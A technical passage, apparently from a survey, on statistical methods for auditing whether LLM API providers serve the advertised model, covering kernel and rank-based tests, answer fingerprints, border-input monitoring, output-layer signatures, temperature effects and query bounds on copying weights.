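The worst case, however, is a distribution spread evenly over all outcomes, which language models rarely produce. *Instance Optimal Learning* (2015) describes a test for comparing samples with a known reference distribution. The number of samples it needs is an explicit function of that reference, rather than of n alone. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a similar result for two unknown distributions, with a test whose sample count is determined during sampling. If ten tokens have nearly all the probability, the observer can group the rest as one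 outcome, and √n falls from about 180 to about 3. The observer will then miss a change confined to the grouped tokens, but that change can't be large in total variation if both models rarely produce those tokens.

Short questions can concentrate the output this strongly. When Bruckner asked models for one-word answers such as a random number or color, the most common answer to a question typically made up 71 percent of the samples. The median entropy was 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss.

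### Comparing whole replies with a string kernel

Gao and colleagues collect replies to the same prompts from the API and from the reference weights, then test whether the two sets come from the same distribution. Since two samples of 50 tokens almost never match exactly, they compare replies using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of any two replies. The one that worked best, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which both replies have the same token.

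The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If both sets of replies come from the same distribution, replies from different sets are as similar on average as replies from the same set, so the MMD is near zero. To see how large the MMD can get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute it each time. If the original MMD is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent.

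For one-token replies, the MMD with this kernel is Σ(p_i − q_i)². Chan and colleagues proved that detecting an MMD of ε² takes on the order of √b/ε² samples, where b is an upper limit on both Σp_i² and Σq_i². The vocabulary size does not appear in this formula. Unlike Hellinger distance, however, the MMD does not weight differences by how rare a token is. It is 0.0002 for both the near-fair coins (0.50 and 0.51) and the rare-heads coins (0 and 0.01), although their H² values differ by a factor of a hundred. An auditor therefore can't convert an MMD into a query count without also knowing the distributions.

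For longer replies, the Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position. If one model outputs "a a" or "b b" with equal probability and another outputs "a b" or "b a" with equal probability, the MMD is zero, even though a single reply would identify the model. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the kernel needs few samples to detect the changes that providers are likely to make.

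Each test in the main simulations used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, with ten replies per prompt from each source and up to 50 tokens per reply. The table shows the test's power, or how often it detected a change, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The rounded versions store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognize its own text.

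| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The same kind of rounding can be obvious in one model and undetectable at this sample size in another. Larger changes were easier to find. The test detected a sampling temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 at least 97 percent of the time. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When it compared replies character by character, it detected a swap to a different model 100 percent of the time, unless both models were Llamas, in which case the rate ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

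They also tried a kernel that counts only identical replies, which worked much better when the replies were concentrated on fewer answers. It detected 4-bit rounding of Llama-3 8B only 5 percent of the time on the Wikipedia prompts, but 77 percent of the time on programming problems, which have fewer plausible answers.

For the audit of 31 commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate to 1 percent and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each test cost less than a dollar. The audit flagged 11 endpoints, four from Amazon Bedrock, four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

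A deviation does not necessarily make a model worse. The Fireworks endpoint solved 68 percent of the programming problems and Meta's weights at full precision solved 67 percent, but Groq's endpoint for the same model solved 26 percent. The test detects a change, but the customer still has to find out whether it matters.

### One query per prompt

The kernel test sends each prompt to the API several times, and a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and answer those prompts with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the API only once. They draw many replies from a local copy of the advertised model instead, where extra samples are easy to draw.

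Their test gives each reply a score. For every token in the reply, the auditor uses the local model to rank the vocabulary from most to least probable and records the token's rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so less predictable replies score higher. The auditor then finds the position of the API reply's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the scores of 100 local replies to the same prompt. If the API serves the same model, every position is equally likely, so the positions from 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor checks this with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test.

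An auditor who doesn't know the alternative model has reason to spread queries over many prompts. Repeating the single best input is enough, as shown earlier, but finding that input requires knowing both models. Without that knowledge, the auditor could easily pick a prompt on which the two models agree, and repeating it would reveal no difference between them.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send a fraction of queries to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over all fractions from zero to one. At their false alarm rate of 5 percent, a test that could not detect the substitution would score about 0.05. Both tests in the table used 100 API queries.

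| Substitute | Rank-based test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The rank-based test did better on 4-bit rounding, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit rounding with 100 queries. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the rank-based test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for any prompt on which the substitute would produce unusual scores.

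### Changes that the tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a provider could substitute a model without being caught. They trained text classifiers on 10,000 replies from each of several models and from their 8-bit versions. The classifiers identified which version had written a new reply with 48 to 52 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same classifiers had distinguished entirely different models with about 98 percent accuracy.

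The 8-bit versions can still be detected by combining evidence from many replies. A classifier judges one reply at a time, and its accuracy can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions over replies. If TV is 0.05, even the best possible classifier is right only 52.5 percent of the time. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, 250 replies from each source were enough to detect 8-bit rounding of Llama-3 70B every time.

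A provider can weaken the evidence further by using the substitute for only some queries. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the kernel test's power fell to about 5 percent, the same as its false alarm rate, when the 8-bit version produced 20 percent of the replies. Hellinger distance explains the large drop. If the substitute handles a fraction r of the queries and its probabilities differ only moderately from the original's, H² shrinks roughly in proportion to r², so at 20 percent the auditor needs about 25 times as many queries as for full substitution. If the substitute often gives replies that the original almost never gives, H² shrinks only in proportion to r, and the auditor needs about five times as many.

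Other checks failed for simpler reasons:

- Models that Cai and colleagues asked to identify themselves usually gave only a family name and a developer. The provider can change even that with a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the user's text.
- Benchmark scores hardly changed. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent.
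- A provider can recognize published benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on software alone can reliably catch a determined provider. They suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which code and weights are running. In their trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using such an environment reduced throughput by less than 3 percent when 64 requests ran at once. But this approach requires the provider's cooperation, and customers have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

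### Recognizing which model wrote the replies

An auditor may want to know which model produced some text, as well as whether it came from the advertised one. In *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) ask whether a suspect model wrote most of the computer programs in a collection. They consider this intractable with samples alone because there are too many possible programs, so they assume that the auditor can also get the suspect model's probability for any given program. This is possible for an open-weight model or an API that returns log probabilities.

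The Anubis tool sorts programs into buckets by their probability under the suspect model, each covering a factor of two. For texts of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, around 780 buckets replace about 10^235 possible texts. Anubis draws fresh programs from the suspect model and checks whether they fall into the buckets in the same proportions as the programs under investigation. It then compares the programs within each bucket, because two different distributions can fill the buckets in the same proportions.

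The researchers tested Anubis on 164 programming problems, using code from three models with between one and three billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a collection written mostly by the suspect model scores higher than one that is not, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With about 2,000 programs per problem, Anubis scored above 0.9 when separating collections in which the suspect wrote at least 90 percent of the programs from those in which it wrote at most 30 percent. The number of samples required by the underlying algorithm's proven guarantee still grows with √n, so this result depends on real code being far more concentrated than in the worst case.

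Bruckner's method needs only one-word answers and no probabilities. The battery consists of ten questions in four languages, giving 40 combinations, and most models answered each combination 30 times. Collecting 326,047 answers from 165 models cost about $34. The set of answer frequencies for all 40 combinations is the model's fingerprint, and Bruckner measures the distance between two fingerprints by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With p and q as the two distributions and m as their average,

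JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The JSD in bits lies between H² and 1.44H², so it is nearly the same measure as squared Hellinger distance. It stays finite when p and q have no outcome in common, because m assigns positive probability to every outcome that p or q can produce.

To see whether a fingerprint can verify a model's identity, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the halves with each other and with halves from other models. The median distance was 0.140 for the same model and 0.463 for different models. Any threshold between "same" and "different" produces some false alarms and some missed substitutions. The equal error rate, where these two rates are equal, was 7.3 percent with all 40 combinations, 10.6 percent with eight combinations (about 120 queries) and 23.3 percent with one. At 7.3 percent, an auditor who checked 165 honest endpoints would wrongly flag about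 12 of them, so a failed check should be investigated before anyone is accused.

Identifying a model's family was harder. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor and was right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. Further training can erase the family resemblance. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models derives from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

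### Different models and small changes

Telling two unrelated models apart takes far fewer queries than detecting a small change in one model. The distance of 0.14 between halves of the same model's answers is sampling noise. Subtracting it from the typical distance between different models leaves about 0.32, which means H² is at least about 0.22. By the 1/H² law, an observer who knew both fingerprints exactly could typically tell the two models apart after about five one-word answers. Bruckner's test uses more answers because it must estimate the distributions from samples and also separate closely related models.

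Suppose a provider rounds the weights, which changes the logits on some prompt by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05 under the model's own output distribution. H² is then about 0.0003. Even an observer who knows both versions needs about 300 one-token answers to identify the right one two times in three, and an auditor who doesn't know what has changed may need many more. Longer replies help because every token can add evidence. If each token adds at most δ² to the squared distance, a 50-token reply can provide up to 50 times as much evidence as a single token.

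The best prompts may also differ between the two tasks. Asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while other models preferred 47 or 53. This prompt quickly distinguishes Qwen3-Max from those models, but a slightly altered Qwen3-Max would probably still answer 42 nearly every time.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) studies services that pass requests on to other providers, and it evaluates the two tasks separately. Its benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families, including substitutions within a family. One part measures how often the auditor detects that an endpoint is not serving the claimed model. Another measures how often the auditor names the actual model and, when only some requests go to a substitute, how accurately it estimates the share that do.

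With models that reason before answering, a provider could also serve the right weights but let them reason less than the customer paid for. Bruckner left out models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, since their answers come from a different process than a direct one-word reply. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (November 2026) presents a method for auditing reasoning effort without a reference model.

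### Hardware noise and system prompts

A common objection to these audits is that the same weights can produce different outputs on different systems, because processors round intermediate results differently and providers use different software. Cai and colleagues compared replies from several APIs with replies from local copies of two models, always taking the most probable token. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in logits can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on that choice.

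Sampled distributions are less fragile, because a small change in logits causes only a small change in probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on Nvidia A100 and A6000 processors, the rank-based test reported a difference in 6 to 9 percent of trials, close to its intended false alarm rate of 5 percent, and the kernel test did so in 8 to 14 percent. Hardware noise therefore produced some extra false alarms, but both tests reported differences far more often at the endpoints where they found clear deviations. For example, they did so in about 99 percent of trials for Llama-3.2 3B served by the provider Novita.

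Changing the whole serving system has a larger effect. Bruckner found a median distance of 0.227 between fingerprints of the same model at different providers, compared with 0.140 within one set of answers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUROC for verifying a model fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 provider pairs were further apart than the closest 5 percent of different-model pairs. Some of these providers may have altered the model, but the distances alone can't separate that from differences in software.

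An auditor can test whether two distributions are close rather than identical. Daskalakis and colleagues show that the number of samples rises to the order of n/log n if the test must accept every distribution within a small total variation or Hellinger distance of the reference. But if the auditor knows the reference probabilities, the test can tolerate a small χ² divergence, Σ(p_i − q_i)²/q_i, where q is the reference, and still need only √n/ε² samples. Hardware noise should usually fit this condition. If it changes every logit by at most h, each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2h), so the χ² divergence is at most about 4h² for small h. If the auditor has only samples from the reference, tolerating a small χ² divergence also takes on the order of n/log n samples.

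Another objection is that a provider can use a system prompt to change the replies a great deal without changing the weights. Zhu and colleagues tried hidden prompts designed to remove a model's safety restrictions, and their test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the scale used in the table above. The test correctly detected a difference, but an auditor would have been wrong to conclude that the provider had replaced the model.

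Harmless formatting differences can also make a test report that two models differ. Hugging Face's service left out a space at the beginning of Mistral's replies, which shifted every character by one position. The kernel test reported a difference in every trial before Zhu and colleagues restored the space, and in 21 percent of trials afterward. Gao and colleagues had to check the template that wraps each user's message, because the standard version for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date. They compared the APIs' prompt token counts with their own and found that the providers were using the older Llama 3 template, which doesn't include the date.

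These cases show that a positive result applies to the whole service, including its weights, software, settings and any hidden text. That may be enough for a customer who wants the advertised behavior. To find the cause, an auditor with the original weights can build specific candidates, such as a 4-bit version or the original model with a likely system prompt, and compute how probable the API's replies are under each. Comparing any two candidates is then a test between two known distributions, which avoids the extra factor of √n.

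## What limits the input in a deployed language model

Gu and colleagues take the input limit E as given. In a deployed language model, the network's design fixes the length of the vector that enters the output layer, and the observer's text determines its direction. If the API offers a temperature setting, the observer can also scale that vector.

### Normalization fixes the length

Gu and colleagues justify the limit with batch normalization, which rescales each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of training examples. This controls the average length of the vectors, but a single vector can still be much longer than the rest, so batch normalization alone does not guarantee a fixed limit E.

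Language models use a stricter method. Just before the output layer, many of them apply root-mean-square (RMS) normalization. It takes a vector h of d numbers and computes

x = h / √(s + (h₁² + … + h_d²)/d),

where s is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of s, x always has length √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096. Multiplying h by a thousand leaves x almost unchanged, so the enormous inputs that separate nearly equal softmax models never reach the output layer. Other models use layer normalization, which first subtracts the average of the entries and also produces vectors of length √d.

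Most models then multiply each coordinate of x by a learned number, called a gain, before applying the output matrix W. An observer who knows the weights can fold the gains into W by multiplying each column by its gain. This gives a softmax model with E = √d. Row changes between two models should be measured after this step, because a gain of 2 doubles the effect of any change in its column.

Normalization rules out short inputs as well as long ones. The constant s allows slightly shorter vectors, but with s = 0.00001, the mean square of h would have to fall to about 0.000003 to halve the length of x. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, measured the lengths in Llama 3, where d is 4,096, and found them tightly clustered just below the maximum. An observer cannot get a shorter input by changing the prompt, even when one would work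 best, as with the scaled copy whose best input was 2.4.

An input of length 64 can still give a token a high probability. In the earlier example with 100,000 tokens and both R and E equal to 1, no token could have a probability above 0.000074. With E = 64, rows of length 0.09 can be enough to give a token a probability of one half.

### Text reaches only some inputs

An API user can reach only inputs x that some prompt produces. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, like Llama 3's, allows 128,256 one-token prompts and about 16 billion two-token prompts. Even 16 billion points cover very little of a sphere in 4,096 dimensions.

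Suppose an update moves every row of the output matrix by 0.001 along the same line, half in one direction and half in the other, and the two groups of tokens are equally likely on every prompt. For an input of length 64 pointing along this line, the update changes each logit by 0.064. A random input of that length has a component of only about 1 along the line, so the update changes each logit by about 0.001. The table shows how many queries the best test would need if each prompt's input were a random point on the sphere.

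| Input | Component along the line | Queries for 2/3 success |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly along the line | 64 | about 180 |
| Best two-token prompt | about 6.6 | about 17,000 |
| Best one-token prompt | about 4.5 | about 37,000 |
| Typical prompt | about 1 | about 740,000 |

The table gives only a sense of scale, because real prompts do not produce random vectors. Networks map similar prompts to nearby vectors and use some directions much more than others. A lower bound calculated with E = 64 holds for every prompt, but the actual number of queries needed could be thousands of times larger.

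If the update also changes earlier layers, the two models compute different vectors from the same prompt. Both vectors have length 64, but they can be up to 128 apart even if the output matrix has not changed. A bound based on row changes then no longer applies, so the observer has to use the more general form of the theorem, in which the prompts are the inputs.

### Why the theorem fits the output layer better than attention

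Gu and colleagues had attention in mind because they wanted to know whether limited sampling could distinguish parts of a language model that have different abilities. An attention unit scores each earlier position in the text, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights, and outputs a weighted average of vectors from those positions, without drawing anything at random.

If an attention unit in one model gave three positions the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a unit in another model gave them 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, the units' weighted averages would normally differ on the first query. Anyone who could read those averages would not need repeated queries, but an API user sees only their effect on the final token, after many more layers of computation.

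Attention also lacks the fixed matrix of a softmax model, where A stays the same while the observer changes x. The network computes the attention matrix from the prompt, with one row for each position, so a new prompt changes both the matrix and the input. The output layer does have a fixed matrix, with one row per token, and the model draws its answer from the resulting probabilities, as the theorem assumes.

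### The ellipse of possible outputs

Because x has a fixed length, the possible inputs to the output layer lie on a sphere. The output matrix stretches the sphere by different amounts in different directions, which turns it into a high-dimensional ellipse. Every list of logits the model can produce lies on this ellipse. If the normalization layer adds a learned bias, the ellipse moves but keeps its shape.

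Finlayson and colleagues use the ellipse to identify models. A verifier needs the log probability of every token in the vocabulary at one step and the weights of the model's last layers, but not the prompt or the rest of the network. It subtracts the average log probability from each entry to get the logits, up to a shared shift that has no effect. It then reverses the output layer's calculation and checks whether the resulting vector has the right length.

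In experiments with outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss, the model that produced an output was always closest to it, by several orders of magnitude. The test could even distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

With one full list of log probabilities, a verifier can tell apart two models that might otherwise take thousands of sampled tokens to distinguish. Sampled tokens cannot replace the list, because estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion token would take billions of queries. Most APIs don't provide the full list. If an endpoint returns only its top 20 log probabilities, a verifier can sometimes rule a model out but can't confirm a match.

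Some changes that matter to customers also leave the ellipse the same. Providers that store weights at lower precision usually don't round the output layer, so the rounded model has the same ellipse as the original. Detecting the rounding requires comparing the points on the ellipse that the two models produce for the same prompts, which can be done with sampled tokens.

An outsider would find it hard to work out the ellipse from a model's outputs. For d = 4,096, this takes about 8.4 million lists of log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough data would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The computing time for fitting the ellipse grows as d⁶, and they extrapolate that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model.

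### Temperature as input scaling

Dividing every logit by the temperature τ has the same effect as dividing the input x by τ, because (Ax)_i / τ = (A(x/τ))_i. At a temperature of 0.1, an input of length 64 acts like one of length 640.

Temperature therefore loosens the limit on the length of x but doesn't change its direction, so the observer still needs a prompt that points x in a useful direction. For most inputs, a very low temperature makes both models return the same token almost every time, just as a very long x does.

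Raising the temperature can help an observer tell two models apart when their outputs are too certain. To distinguish a model from the scaled copy whose weights are 1 percent larger, an observer who can only use an input of 10 needs about 1.7 million queries at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 4.2 has the same effect as lowering the input to its best value, about 2.4, and reduces the number of queries to about 17,000.

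Lowering the temperature can also expose a difference that a longer input cannot, because temperature divides the bias too. If two models differ only by 0.01 in one token's bias, telling them apart at a temperature of 1 takes at least about 30,000 queries, however long the input is. At a temperature of 0.1, the difference in logits becomes 0.1, and about 300 queries can be enough.

A company that lets customers set any temperature can't rely on normalization to keep its models hard to tell apart. Fixing the temperature at 1 restores the limit E = √d on the size of the input.

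### Which providers still accept a temperature

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all restricted the temperature setting on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting it can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026. The gateway OpenRouter (2026) lists it as unsupported and ignored on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts it, judging by a November release note that describes how a non-default temperature affects the watermark in that model's text.

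Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse answers. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, that model ignores any custom temperature. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Google plans to have future generations return an error when a custom temperature is set. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed.

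| Model | Effect of setting a temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Changes the sampling |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |
| Gemini 3 | Changes the sampling, but Google advises against it |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None |
| GPT-5 | Causes an error unless the value is 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Changes the sampling only with reasoning turned off |

Silently ignoring a setting is worse for an observer than returning an error. An observer who requests temperature 0 and gets varied answers may conclude that several tokens are tied for most likely, when the service is actually sampling at temperature 1. Many companies that host open-weight models still accept the temperature setting, and the cheapest known way to detect changes from tokens alone depends on it.

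### Why ties make low temperatures useful

For a small update to a model, the evidence in one sampled token depends on the variance of the logit changes divided by τ², which Chauvin and colleagues write as a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = (1/τ²) Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)².

Here p_i is the probability of token i at temperature τ, v_i is the rate at which the update changes that token's logit, and v̄ is the average of v_i under these probabilities. If only the output matrix changes, in direction M, then v_i is (Mx)_i, and ν is the largest value of this variance over the allowed inputs. If earlier layers change as well, v_i also includes the effect of the change in x.

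Lowering the temperature τ increases the factor 1/τ². But if a single token has the highest logit, the variance shrinks much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the signal approaches 0 as τ does. The variance shrinks in the same way when an input outside the wedge gets longer.

If several tokens tie for the highest logit, the variance approaches a fixed value as τ falls, while 1/τ² keeps growing, so the signal grows without limit. The only exception is an update that changes all the tied logits equally, which a random update does with probability zero.

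Suppose only two tokens matter, and an update changes the difference between their logits by 0.01. The following table shows how many queries an observer who knows both versions of the model would need to tell them apart.

| Temperature | Queries if the tokens tie | Queries if one leads by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 30,000 | about 32,000 |
| 0.2 | about 1,200 | about 4,200 |
| 0.1 | about 300 | about 11,000 |
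| 0.05 | about 74 | about 410,000 |
| 0.01 | 4 | more than 10²¹ |

At temperature 1, the tie makes almost no difference to how easy the update is to detect. At 0.01, the tie makes the update obvious, but a lead of only 0.5 hides it completely.

Geometrically, lowering the temperature moves a border input outward along the boundary between two tokens' regions. Almost any update shifts that boundary slightly and leaves the input on one side, so the updated model returns a single token.

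### Why exact ties occur

Chauvin and colleagues observed many exact ties, which would almost never happen if logits could take any real value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations between runs.

Computers store logits with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both round to 20.

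Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different answers when the top logits are nearly tied, because the logits can vary slightly from run to run. The logits vary partly because a server processes the prompt together with a changing number of other requests. Rounding alone would not make the answer vary if the software always broke ties the same way.

This noise limits how sensitive a border input can be. If it typically moves the gap between two logits by 0.05, an update that moves the gap by 0.001 will barely change how often each token is chosen. The error bounds that Chauvin and colleagues prove assume that the noise favors tied tokens equally and that successive answers are independent, but neither has to be true.

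### Finding and monitoring border inputs

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) works without the model's weights or log probabilities. It first sends many very short prompts, usually a single token each, at the lowest temperature available. It sends each prompt three times and keeps those that produce different answers. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this check three times out of four, since three fair draws all give the same token with probability 1/4.

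Using three samples per prompt takes fewer queries to find each border input than using two, and a fourth sample reduces the number further only if more than 75 percent of prompts are border inputs. If 2 percent of prompts are border inputs, finding one takes about 200 queries on average. B3IT then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to record the model's usual answers.

To check for a change, the observer sends the same prompts again and, in the simplest version of the test, reports a change if a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. Suppose a prompt originally gave two tokens equally often, and an update leaves only one of them. H² is then 0.29, as in the earlier case of two tied top tokens against one, so the observer needs very few queries.

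With one prompt and three new samples, though, this test gives too many false alarms. An unchanged model returns the same token all three times with probability 1/4, and this looks the same as a collapse to one token. Ten new samples reduce this probability to about 0.2 percent.

Several prompts work better than one. Chauvin and colleagues sampled five prompts three times each and averaged the total variation distances between the old and new answers to each prompt. If every prompt has a fair two-way tie, each of the five gives three identical answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks. After an update that breaks all five ties, this happens every time.

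Spreading queries over several prompts also protects against missing an update that leaves one tie intact. In tests, five prompts with ten samples each worked better than one prompt with fifty.

### Tests on altered open models

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. They altered each model in several ways and by widely varying amounts:

- They trained it further on between 1 and 4,096 examples.
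- They deleted weights, in some variants only about one in a million.
- They added random noise to the weights, with a standard deviation as low as about one billionth.

Of the 20,000 short prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 were border inputs, or roughly 0.5 to 6 percent. OLMo 2 began its answer to every prompt with the same token, so the second token was used for that model.

They scored each method by AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for Anubis), where guessing scores 0.5. They also calculated the cost of checking a model hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

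| Method | Yearly cost | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| B3IT | $2.2 | 0.90 |
| Kernel test at temperature 0 | about $2.2 | 0.61 |
| Kernel test at temperature 0 | $67 | 0.88 |

The kernel test, which Gao and colleagues developed for ordinary prompts, was the best of the other methods that use only tokens, but it needed about 30 times the budget to come close to B3IT. A method that uses log probabilities did somewhat better than B3IT. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 after one step of further training.

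An AUC of 0.90 does not mean that 90 percent of alarms are correct. Hourly monitoring makes 8,760 checks a year, so even a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. An observer can reduce false alarms by acting only when a difference persists, but this also delays correct alarms.

### Results on commercial APIs

Border inputs were common in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints that serve 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 one-token prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73 percent of the endpoints. The share rose to 76 percent with 2,000 prompts, and to 78 percent when they included endpoints that must reason before answering. They chose inexpensive endpoints, most of which serve open-weight models, so the share could be very different for the most expensive proprietary models.

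Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on an endpoint for a different model were only 1.07 times those of other prompts. The ratio was 2.40 when another provider served the same model. An observer therefore has to search each endpoint separately, and a provider can't easily guess which prompts an observer is using.

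Before this search, Chauvin and colleagues had found border inputs on 53 of an earlier selection of 93 endpoints and checked those 53 once a day for 23 days. To filter out brief fluctuations, they counted a change only if the average total variation distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for an equally long period. Eight endpoints met this condition.

The provider Together AI confirmed one of the eight changes in its public changelog. On January 29, 2026, it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Two other changes, both to the same version of DeepSeek-V3, may have been similar replacements. For the remaining five, no public record shows whether the provider changed the weights, the software or something else.

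At the average prices of these endpoints, hourly monitoring would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year. The initial search cost less than a cent.

### Hidden reasoning and temperature zero

An observer using B3IT must see the first token that a model generates. Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer. If the API returns this text, the observer can use its first token. Two endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock did not return it, so Chauvin and colleagues could not search them for border inputs.

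Newer proprietary models make this obstacle more common. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can't turn off that model's reasoning, and the API omits the reasoning text by default. The first visible token then depends on all the hidden reasoning before it. Two runs may reach different answers because their reasoning diverged early, even if neither had a tie at the first visible token.

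The general theorem still covers a model with hidden reasoning, but the observer can no longer get a cheap signal from a tie at the first token. Each query also costs more because the customer pays for the reasoning.

Temperature 0 causes a separate problem in that many endpoints behaved differently at exactly 0 than the theory suggests for temperatures approaching 0. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that providers treat 0 as a special case. The observer should therefore use the same temperature for the reference samples and for every later check, because a switch from 0 to 0.01 could look like a change in the model.

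A slightly higher temperature throughout only partly solves the problem. It makes the search easier because more prompts give varied answers, but many of these prompts have only a near tie and are less sensitive to an update.

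## What the count implies for copying a model

Someone who wants to copy a model by querying it may try to recover its weights, or may train a second model to give similar answers. The query count sets a minimum on the number of queries needed to recover the weights from sampled tokens. It puts almost no limit on copying answers, and the large copying campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 worked by collecting answers.

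### From recovering weights to telling two models apart

Suppose a procedure for copying a softmax model submits inputs of length at most E, receives one token per query, and, with probability at least 2/3, outputs an estimate of the model's matrix in which every row is within r of the true row. An observer who has to decide whether the model's matrix is A or B could run this procedure and choose whichever candidate is closer to the output. If A and B are more than 2r apart, no output can be within r of both, so the observer is right whenever the procedure succeeds. Recovering the matrix therefore takes at least as many queries as telling A from B.

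Adding the same vector to every row leaves the outputs unchanged, so a copier can recover the matrix only up to such a shift. We therefore measure the distance between two matrices after shifting every row of one by the vector that brings the two closest together. This distance still obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument holds.

If we substitute 2r for ε in the lower bound that Gu and colleagues proved, recovery takes at least about 0.12/(r²E²) queries, which is about 190 when r = 0.025 and E = 1. The bound assumes that the procedure works for both candidates.

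Some pairs of models give a much higher minimum number of queries. With 100,000 tokens, an observer needs about 7 million queries to tell the all-zero matrix from a copy with one row changed by 0.1. Any procedure that can copy every matrix with an error slightly below 0.025 in each row could tell these two apart, so it needs at least that many queries.

### Why recovery costs far more than the minimum

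Recovering a model's weights takes far more information than telling two candidates apart, which takes only one bit. A matrix with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns has about 410 million weights. Suppose each weight is either 0.03 or −0.03, with its sign chosen at random. Recovering the rows to within 0.025 then reveals the sign of every weight, or 410 million bits. One token out of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so recovery takes at least about 25 million queries, whatever inputs the copier chooses.

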